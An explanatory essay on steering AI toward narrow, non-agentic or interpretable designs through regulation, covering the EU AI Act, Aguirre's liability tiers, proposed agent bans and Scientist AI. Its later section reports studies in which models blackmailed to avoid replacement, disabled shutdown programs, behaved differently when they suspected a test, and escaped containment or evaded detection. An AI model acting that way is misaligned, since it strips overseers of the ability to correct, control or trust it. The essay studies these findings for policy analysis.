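# Using regulatory categories to steer AI toward safer designs

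## What it means to steer design with regulatory categories

In October 2019 the Chinese drone maker DJI released the Mavic Mini, a 249-gram camera drone. That is one gram below the weight at which recreational owners in the United States must register a drone with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *249 gram Mavic Mini* (The Drone Girl, 2019) reports that DJI built a 199-gram version for Japan, where the rules differed.

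A law that puts lighter duties on one category of product gives manufacturers a reason to build products that fit that category. Steering design with regulatory categories means using that effect on purpose. A legislator or agency picks a kind of product it prefers, lowers the cost of supplying it, and leaves the alternatives legal for anyone willing to accept heavier duties. The favoured category is the legal class with lighter duties, lower taxes or less liability. The burden difference is how much more it costs to comply in the heavier category than in the lighter one, counting delay and legal exposure as well as fees. Several proposals would apply this method to artificial intelligence by favouring systems that do a single job, systems that do not act on their own, or systems whose reasoning a person can follow.

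### Redirection as a side effect and as an aim

Lighter drones seem to have been a side effect of the FAA's 250-gram limit rather than its purpose. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's vice-president for policy, wrote on DJI's website that the limit was "intended only as a threshold for registration". He said the company "took that as a challenge" and fitted as many features as it could under the limit.

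The US Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, redirects manufacturers deliberately. Its *Conventional Reduced Risk Pesticide Program* speeds up the review of pesticides that pose less risk than the conventional ones already on sale, with the stated goal of quickly registering alternatives to neurotoxins, carcinogens and groundwater contaminants. Under the fee schedule in the United States Code's *Pesticide registration service fees* (2022), the ordinary review of a new active ingredient for use on food takes 36 months and costs $1,079,356, while a reduced-risk review takes 27 months and costs $899,464. The nine months saved are probably worth more to a company than the roughly $180,000 saved in fees, since a successful product can earn a good deal in that time. Companies cannot print the reduced-risk status on their labels, but the EPA believes they use it in marketing anyway.

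The EPA also decides the classification itself, whereas a drone maker can determine its product's category by weighing it. A pesticide company presents its case, and an agency committee votes. The committee compares each proposed use of a pesticide with the products already registered for that use, so a chemical can qualify for use on one crop but not on another.

How one judges a rule depends on whether regulators intended it to redirect design. If the FAA wanted a register of the drones that could hurt someone, its rule works as long as the owners of those drones register, whatever DJI builds. A programme meant to change products fails if manufacturers keep making the old ones, or if they reach the favoured category without making anything safer. Its designers therefore have to ask whether the difference in burden between categories is large enough to justify a redesign, a question that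 regulators writing an ordinary registration rule can ignore.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability and regulation for AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. The stated aim is to "channel AI development toward safer alternatives". Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

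### The forms of the tool

Governments can favour a category in at least six ways:

- An exemption removes a duty altogether, as with registration for the lightest recreational drones.
- A lighter tier keeps some duties and drops the rest. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maker of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, while the maker of software that sorts job applications will owe risk assessments, logs and technical documentation.
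- A safe harbour protects whoever meets its conditions from a given liability or duty. Aguirre would make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for harm without proof of fault, and let developers of narrow or passive systems answer only for their faults.
- A tax rate can fall as a product improves. Many European governments tax cars according to the carbon dioxide they emit per kilometre.
- Faster approval brings a product to market sooner, as with reduced-risk pesticides.
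- A uniform duty can be easier for some designs to meet. US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, a simple matter with a short list of weighted factors and a harder one with a large neural network.

These forms put pressure on a firm in different ways. A tax can change a little with every gram of carbon dioxide, whereas an exemption usually creates a notch, where a tiny change in the product causes a jump in the duties that apply to it. Liability costs nothing until something goes wrong, so a developer who thinks a disaster unlikely, or who could never pay for one, may discount it heavily. Aguirre starts with liability because it is faster. Legislators can clarify who pays for harm before anyone has written detailed technical standards, and the safe harbours can turn into lighter regulatory tiers once those standards exist.

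The lender's duty to give reasons differs from the rest because the law contains no favoured category. Every lender has the same duty, but how hard it is to meet depends on how the lender's model is built. A lender cannot avoid the duty by renaming its model, but it only has to produce the reasons, and no one checks that the model is simple.

### Narrowness, lack of agency and interpretability

Proposals for AI mostly favour three traits: narrowness, lack of agency and interpretability. A narrow system is restricted to one task or a few related ones, which is appealing because its scope is predictable. Aguirre points out that a top chess program may make moves no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. A system lacks agency if it does not pursue goals by choosing and taking actions over several steps, so a person has to act on its output before it can affect the world. A model is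 interpretable if a person can follow its actual reasons for an output. A model that needs a second program to explain its outputs afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation may not match what the model did.

A self-driving car is narrow, since it only drives, but it lacks the other two properties. It chooses its own actions from moment to moment and relies on neural networks that nobody can read line by line. Even its narrowness is imperfect because, as Aguirre notes, driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world.

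GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, lacks agency when it only answers questions in a chat window. It is not narrow, since it writes code, drafts letters and summarises case law, and it is not interpretable, since its workings consist of an enormous set of numbers. Developers can easily give it agency by putting it inside a wrapper, a program that feeds the model's outputs back to it and lets it use other software. Hobbyists did this within weeks of its release, with unimpressive results. Because passive systems can be modified this way, Aguirre's safe harbour for them covers only those that remain very limited in their ability to act "even under modest modification". He counts GPT-4 as passive, though his wording makes that debatable.

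For interpretability alone, the best example is STRIPS, a planning program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute gave to a robot called Shakey around 1970. STRIPS took a goal in logical notation and a list of possible actions, each with written preconditions and effects, and searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. Shakey then carried out the plan by rolling through several rooms and pushing boxes. Shakey was an agent, and STRIPS could plan in any domain that someone described to it, yet a person could read exactly why each step was in the plan. It was much less general than GPT-4, but stronger examples are scarce because today's general systems run on neural networks, which are hard to interpret.

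Agency is also distinct from autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A coding assistant that plans twenty steps but waits for permission before each one has agency but little autonomy. A spam filter is autonomous because it deletes mail without anyone approving each deletion, though it has hardly any agency.

Some writers group several of these traits under the name "tool AI", meaning AI built to serve human users under their control rather than to act as an independent agent. The traits included vary by author. Aguirre's three axes are autonomy, generality and intelligence, and don't include interpretability. His version allows quite general systems, as long as they are not high on all three axes.

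### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed law that sorts AI systems into categories. The European Commission describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Ban |
| High risk | CV sorting; exam scoring; credit scoring; robot-assisted surgery | Duties on risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
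| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure to the people who meet them |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; video games | No specific duties |

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that the levels apply only to AI systems. General-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many systems run, have their own rules, which are stricter for models that pose systemic risks.

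An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It qualifies if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. It can also qualify if its use is listed in *Annex III*, which, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. One entry includes software for judging whether a person is creditworthy but excludes software for detecting financial fraud, even though a bank might build both with the same techniques.

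A system's level therefore depends mainly on its use. A credit-scoring system that counts as an AI system is high-risk whether its model is a large neural network or simple enough for a loan officer to check by hand. The main exception is the Article 6(3) filter, which lets a provider exempt certain listed systems from high-risk status, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has separate codes for symbolic AI (which includes rule-based expert systems) and agentic AI, but these codes only determine which outside bodies may assess which systems. Choosing one technique over another does not reduce a developer's duties.

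The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Any change firms have made so far to avoid high-risk status is therefore a response to duties they expect but do not yet have.

The Act divides those duties between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, broadly defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional work. For example, the company that builds a CV-sorting program is the provider, and the employer that runs it is the deployer. Most of the duties that affect design fall on the provider, who also makes the first decision about which category the system belongs to, under the supervision of national authorities. This self-classification depends on the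 system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) derive that purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

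### How a firm can respond to a heavier category

Suppose a company sells software in Europe that ranks job applicants. Annex III covers that use, so the high-risk duties will apply to the company from the end of 2027. It has four options and will presumably compare their costs.

A company can keep the ranking function and comply by assessing the risks, logging the system's activity and writing the documentation, and it can charge more for the product. This outcome is acceptable, since the duties may make the product safer and a customer who needs a ranking still gets one.

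The company might redesign its product by removing the ranking and selling a tool that only puts CVs into a common format for a recruiter to read. Deliberate steering is meant to produce this response, but a redesign lowers the risk only as far as the trait in the law tracks the harm. Legislators often use a proxy that is easier to measure than the harm itself, such as a drone's weight for its danger, and engineers will work on whatever trait the law uses.

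Relabelling a product is cheaper than redesigning it. A company can keep its ranking engine, call the product a talent dashboard and use the terms of service to forbid hiring uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this does not work if the provider's examples or product positioning still promote hiring uses. But the guidelines are not binding, and providers classify their own systems, so a false label can stand until an authority checks it against the marketing material.

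Finally, the company can withdraw the product from Europe or drop it altogether, which removes both its risks and its benefits. Employers with thousands of applications to sort will still want help, and some may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that its maker never offered for hiring. An employer who adapts a chatbot for this purpose may take on the same provider's duties that the software company left Europe to avoid.

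## Proposals to lighten the burden on narrow, tool-like or non-agentic AI

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Several proposals from 2024 and 2025 would instead sort them by how many kinds of task they can do, how well they do them, and how independently they act. The benefits for favoured systems range from milder liability to only an exemption from a ban. Aguirre's plan, the most detailed, combines liability rules, licensing tiers and a cap on computing power.

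### Aguirre's liability rules and computing caps

Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous at what he calls the triple intersection, where one system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He says humans are effective because they have all three, and a machine with all three could replace them outright. He wants legislators to declare building or running such a system "abnormally dangerous", and he compares it to transporting explosives or petrol.

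The resulting strict liability would require no proof of fault. It would also be joint and several, so every company in the supply chain would be responsible and the companies would have to divide the liability among themselves. Aguirre expects ordinary fines to be trivial for large AI companies, so he would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop training a system that endangers the public.

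A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability if its system qualifies for any one of five safe harbours by being small (trained and run with little computing power), weak (below human experts at its intended tasks), narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. For a small system, credible estimates of the computing power would be enough. For the other four, the developer would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the condition, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

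That easier paperwork could undercut the rest of the scheme, because a company with a general, autonomous agent just under the size limit could submit an estimate and escape strict liability without making the agent any narrower or more passive. Aguirre would set the limit at least ten times below his caps on computing power, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training. However, his count for a small model would include the computation used for any larger model whose outputs helped to train it, so a company could not train a giant model and sell a compact copy as a small system.

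The caps apply to every design. No output could draw on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. For scale, Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the product of the model's 405 billion parameters and its 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. The cap on total operations is about 25 times higher. By Aguirre's rough conversion, the speed cap equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at once.

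Aguirre calls computing power a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and he expects the caps to become outdated. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations now would need a tenth as many in two and a half years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on capability.

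### Where real systems fall in the tiers

In Aguirre's licensing tiers, a regulator decides whether a system is strong in each of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and each strong trait moves the system up one tier. The Future of Life Institute had published the same tiers, with somewhat different duties, a month earlier in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025).

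| Tier | Trigger | Duties under Aguirre | Duties under the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Depend on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration before training; approved safety case and independent audits | Registration before training; approved assessment that puts a number on the risk of major harm |
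| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan before training; safety case guaranteeing that risk stays below a set level | Approval of a safety plan before training; mathematical proof of controllability and other requirements |
| 4 | Over either computing cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

The Future of Life Institute gives AlphaFold and GPT-3 as examples of Tier 1 systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has one strong trait, since it is better than any human at its task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could attempt all kinds of writing but did much of it badly. The institute puts OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2 because it is as general as its predecessors and can answer science questions at the level of a doctoral student, but the institute does not count it as autonomous.

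Counting traits gives each one the same weight, and Aguirre concedes that this will sometimes be wrong. He writes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". The exception is sensible, but it means the developer of a narrow system cannot rely on narrowness alone, because the regulator will also look at what the system is for, much as the EU does.

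Neither document classifies an agent from 2026, but their definitions make it fairly easy to do so. One example is a coding agent that plans a requested task, then writes, runs and corrects its own code for hours before anyone looks at the result. It is strong in autonomy, which both documents define as performing many-step tasks without significant human oversight. If it runs on a current general-purpose model, it is also strong in generality, since GPT-4 already was, and in intelligence, since o3 already was. That combination puts it in Tier 3, the tier for artificial general intelligence, or in Tier 4 if its training exceeded the computing cap.

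Under the Future of Life Institute's version, Tier 3 would amount to a ban for now. The developer would have to prove mathematically that the agent can never resist being turned off, and Aguirre says such proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. He would accept a safety case instead, but he hopes companies will not build these systems until they can make them controllable.

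The developer might try to return to Tier 2 by removing the software that lets the model act and selling the same model as a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute counts a system as autonomous if it "is able to perform" many-step tasks, so the chatbot arguably would not count. Aguirre also counts systems that "can easily be made to perform" them, which would keep the chatbot in Tier 3 if a customer could turn it back into an agent with a little code. Under his wording, the developer would have to change the model itself, perhaps by training it for a single field.

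Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of Aguirre's chapter on tool AI, describes which AI systems would remain on the market. Auction-bidding bots, small language models and the Go program AlphaGo are among the least troubling because each is strong in only one way. Companies could also combine several limited components into a more capable system if people could monitor how the components worked together. People would make the important decisions, and any component that acted alone would need a guarantee that stated its probability of failure and justified that figure.

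The chapter acknowledges that diseases would take longer to cure without AGI. It also lists dangers that would remain with tool AI, including help with chemical weapons, mass impersonation, lost jobs and personalised manipulation. Keep The Future Human gives "a clear...maybe" on whether society can manage them.

### Bans and limits aimed at agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made a simpler proposal in the journal *Science* in 2024. They want governments to prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems that could plan far ahead much better than people can. Such an agent might deceive its overseers and remove them from decisions if that helped it reach its goal. Testing could not rule this out, because a real-world test might cause that harm, and an agent might recognise an artificial test and behave well during it.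 The proposal's only relief for other AI systems is that they would stay legal.

A regulator would need a way to recognise a dangerously capable planner before anyone built it. "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in *Science*, proposes treating a system as dangerous if its developer trained it with enough resources to make the dangerous abilities possible. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, supports the proposed ban but points out that training computation is the only specific measure of resources the paper suggests. Many agents get much of their reasoning ability after training, by searching through possible plans while they run, so an agent built on a modest model could fall below the limit.

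Osogami argues that counting the computation an agent uses while running would not solve this. Several copies can work on the same problem in parallel, perhaps without their owners knowing of each other. One run can store results that a later run can use, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

Osogami would instead limit how many consecutive actions an agent may take on its own. If experience shows that agents can take up to T − 1 such actions with very low risk, a regulator can treat a sequence of T actions as low-risk and permit it, then raise the limit again once experience supports another step. Sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions would remain illegal until experience supported them. This turns a favoured category into a sliding scale, so developers would face no large jump in regulatory burden at a single threshold.

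The argument depends on developers being able to identify and remove harmful actions, so that every remaining action is harmless under normal conditions. That seems optimistic for an agent with access to a bank account, since a single transfer could do serious damage. A company might also satisfy the limit by paying someone to press "continue" after every T actions without reading anything.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw their line at a particular ability. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they divide systems into five levels according to how much of the program the model controls:

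- At the lowest level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next.
- A router chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
- A tool-calling system chooses which function to run and what to feed into it.
- A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

They reviewed research, industry surveys and marketing for existing agents, and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grew with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But the risks to people also grew as users gave up control, partly because an early mistake can spread through every later step. The review reasons about what agents could do, so it cannot show how much more often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy. They conclude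 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level of autonomy in two ways, which could classify the same product differently. Their list of levels includes any model that creates and executes new code, which would cover ordinary coding assistants. Their main definition covers only systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". An assistant that tests a ten-line script inside a sealed-off part of a computer is fully autonomous under the first description and probably semi-autonomous under the second. The second is more practical, but a developer could avoid the top level by setting very loose constraints.

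### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The *RISE Act of 2025*, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would give developers relief for publishing information rather than for choosing a design. A developer would be immune from civil claims over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. Her office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

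To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish two documents before release. A model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. A model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden prompt it receives before a user types anything. The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product fails, and update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it misses that deadline and the omission causes harm, it loses the immunity. The immunity does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

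Under the RISE Act, a developer could claim immunity even for the most general and autonomous model it sells. The bill does favour tool-like use, because it defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using tools. But that condition applies to the doctor or lawyer, and the developer does not have to design the product so that anyone can check its work. Developers who sell to the general public, or who keep their instructions secret, would remain under existing liability law.

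The *RISE Act of 2025* has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and the tracking site PolicySoup lists it at the committee stage. Its proposed start date, 1 December 2025, has passed. Unless Congress passes the bill first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### How the 2026 federal proposals sort AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had before them by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators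 inside companies and hold models to government safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification bodies and set no binding federal safety standards.

All three sort AI systems mainly by capability, because their duties apply to advanced models and the power to block a model depends on how dangerous it appears. Hashim and colleagues describe no lighter track for narrow or non-agentic systems in any of them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating autonomy. It would let a federal body require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" when developing frontier models, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That would restrict how companies use AI in their own laboratories, whatever kind of product they sell. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models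 take against third parties. A model that takes no actions would presumably create less liability, so this rule may indirectly favour passive designs.

The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 paid more attention to the developer. Its requirements varied with the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The Act covered agent-like behaviour only as something to report. The definition of a critical safety incident in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

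Other federal drafts also use company size or computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would cover only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that set a fixed computation threshold. Under that bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which is slow given how quickly computation thresholds become outdated.

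### Regulating developers, uses or capabilities instead

The fullest defence of sorting by developer is Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that frontier AI is much more like banking than like pharmaceuticals. American regulators supervise the bank as a whole because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

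Some dangers come from combining models. A company might own a highly autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The two together could be dangerous even if each is fairly safe alone. A regulator using Aguirre's tiers could classify the combination, but only if it learned that the company had connected them. Other dangers don't depend on any model's traits, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system. A duty on the whole company can cover these, and it spares the regulator from deciding when a modified model counts as a new one.

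Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A company could try to split that spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and the attempt would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. If cheap models from smaller companies could help people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would miss those models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem.

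Regulating companies does little to steer design, because a firm above the spending threshold owes the same duties whether it sells chatbots or autonomous agents. However, the sample definition from Ball and Ramakrishnan favours narrow AI by counting only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning that matches or exceeds typical human ability. A company could spend $1 billion on protein-folding software without taking on any of these duties. This rival approach therefore also needs a legal test for generality, though it applies the test to a company's research spending.

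The case for regulating how AI is used starts from the harm it does to people. A narrow, passive model that scores loan applicants can discriminate against thousands of them, yet Aguirre's tiers would place it near the bottom. A law about lending decisions would cover both that model and a general chatbot doing the same job. Regulating uses would also let developers experiment without a licence, which Ball and Ramakrishnan report is the main attraction for supporters.

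Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users cannot manage dangers that arise in training, and that a law about use makes little sense for a system that might defraud or blackmail its own user. They also think use-based laws burden far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job or service. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media. The Texas definition was poor, but a use-based law need not be so broad. The EU AI Act lists its high-risk uses and narrows them with the Article 6(3) filter, although Ball and Ramakrishnan consider that law onerous too.

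The third alternative is to regulate systems by capability, whatever their design. If a system can help someone create a dangerous virus, it hardly matters whether it is a narrow biology model, a chatbot or an agent, and Aguirre concedes this by making an exception for virology. A capability rule also gives companies no reason to disguise an agent as a tool, because changing the interface doesn't make the underlying model less capable.

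Lighter rules for some AI systems require a way to measure which ones qualify, and thresholds based on training compute or cost can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, even though it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

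Regulators would also have to decide which computation to count. Aguirre's accounting rules include the computation used to generate artificial training data with other models, but exclude models that developers tried and discarded. These rules are workable, but another state could choose different ones, and the same model might then be regulated in one place and exempt in another.

A law could regulate AI by its dangerous abilities instead of by computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Design tiers have the same weakness, because a company that wants its chatbot in Tier 2 has a reason not to find out how well it works as an agent. But design tiers give developers of capable systems an option that a pure capability rule lacks. AlphaFold outperforms every human at its task and still belongs in Tier 1, so its developers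 could keep improving it without moving into a more heavily regulated tier, as long as they kept it narrow and left the decisions to people.

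## Are narrow, non-agentic and interpretable systems safer?

Lighter duties for narrow, non-agentic or interpretable AI make the public safer only if those systems do less harm. Keep The Future Human makes a modest version of that claim by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The danger from a chainsaw comes mostly from how someone uses it, whereas a tiger's owner also has to worry about what the tiger will do. The evidence on agency is mainly theory, staged tests and some recent incidents. For interpretability, researchers have measured accuracy directly, at least for small models.

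### Why goals could make a system resist control

A system that plans ahead looks for actions likely to achieve its goal. Some intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental goals, help with almost any goal. They include staying switched on, acquiring money or computing power, and preventing people from changing the goal. A good enough planner running a warehouse would treat a shutdown as an obstacle even if it didn't value its own survival, because it can't ship parcels after someone turns it off.

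Choosing a harmless goal may not solve this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the choice can fail. The developer may specify the goal badly, leaving a loophole that a stronger planner is more likely to find. Or the developer may specify it well, but the system may learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour during training. A system trained to maximise reward could also seize the mechanism that issues its reward and then protect it from people. Where this is feasible, it is the best strategy for getting reward.

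This reasoning fits an ideal planner with one stable goal better than it fits a language model, whose training mixes many kinds of text and reward. Bengio argues in a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that ordinary training is enough to cause trouble. Models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals. Developers then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters, and larger models trained for longer get better at finding actions that earn the reward. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this process and does not claim that the models are conscious.

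Two studies tested for such behaviour directly. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to replace the model with one that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures are weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in an ordinary office. In another version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

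In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish asked models to solve simple maths problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down. Across more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program to finish the task, even when instructed not to interfere. The highest rate of interference was 97%, but rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. This variation makes a strong habit of finishing tasks seem a more likely explanation than a fixed drive to survive, although the habit would still be dangerous in a system that controlled something important.

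Neither experiment included a non-agentic design for comparison, but a model that could only output text could not have edited the shutdown program and would have needed a person to send the blackmail. Harmful behaviour has also appeared outside staged tests. Bengio describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

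### Scientist AI, a design without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without acting on them. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. The group argues that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only affordance would be reporting probabilities.

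A system has no goals if it has no preference about how the world turns out. A chess program has a preference for winning over losing. An image classifier has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does have one if the developer counts errors about one class of image twice as heavily as other errors.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of what caused the observed data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

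P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories are equally probable, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under the first and no chance under the second. The system should estimate a 45% chance of harm. Because both theories explain the data equally well, ordinary training can produce a model that relies entirely on the second and classifies the action as safe.

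*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements for training. First, the developer must record most text as a claim that someone made, so that the system learns to explain why people write about wanting to survive instead of imitating them. Second, training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. For example, a forecaster whose predictions influence voters could improve its record by making its own forecasts come true. Training on a fixed set of past data gives the system no credit for doing this. The developer also may not choose between saved versions of the system by how well they perform after release, because that would reward the same behavior.

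The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would substantially raise the odds of a specified harm even with a safety filter on its answers. The authors sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error, and show that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

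They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a filter that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 important replies each, the filter would have to approve 10,000 dangerous replies. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration. Independence is doubtful, since a single mistaken belief about mental illness could cause thousands of errors at once.

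The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the estimate right. For a regulator, the harder problem may be the ban on rewarding consequences, which the paper calls "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". An inspector would have to examine how the developer trained the system, because the system's answers alone would not show whether the developer had followed the ban.

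In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. In September LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). So far, support for this non-agentic design has come from grants and donations rather than from lighter regulation.

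LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so the case for the design is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into recorded claims but gives no finished method. LawZero will start by making agents safer, before it has a replacement for them. Its first product will be a guardrail that estimates whether an action by another AI system, such as Claude or Gemini, could cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes guardrails as the organisation's main work.

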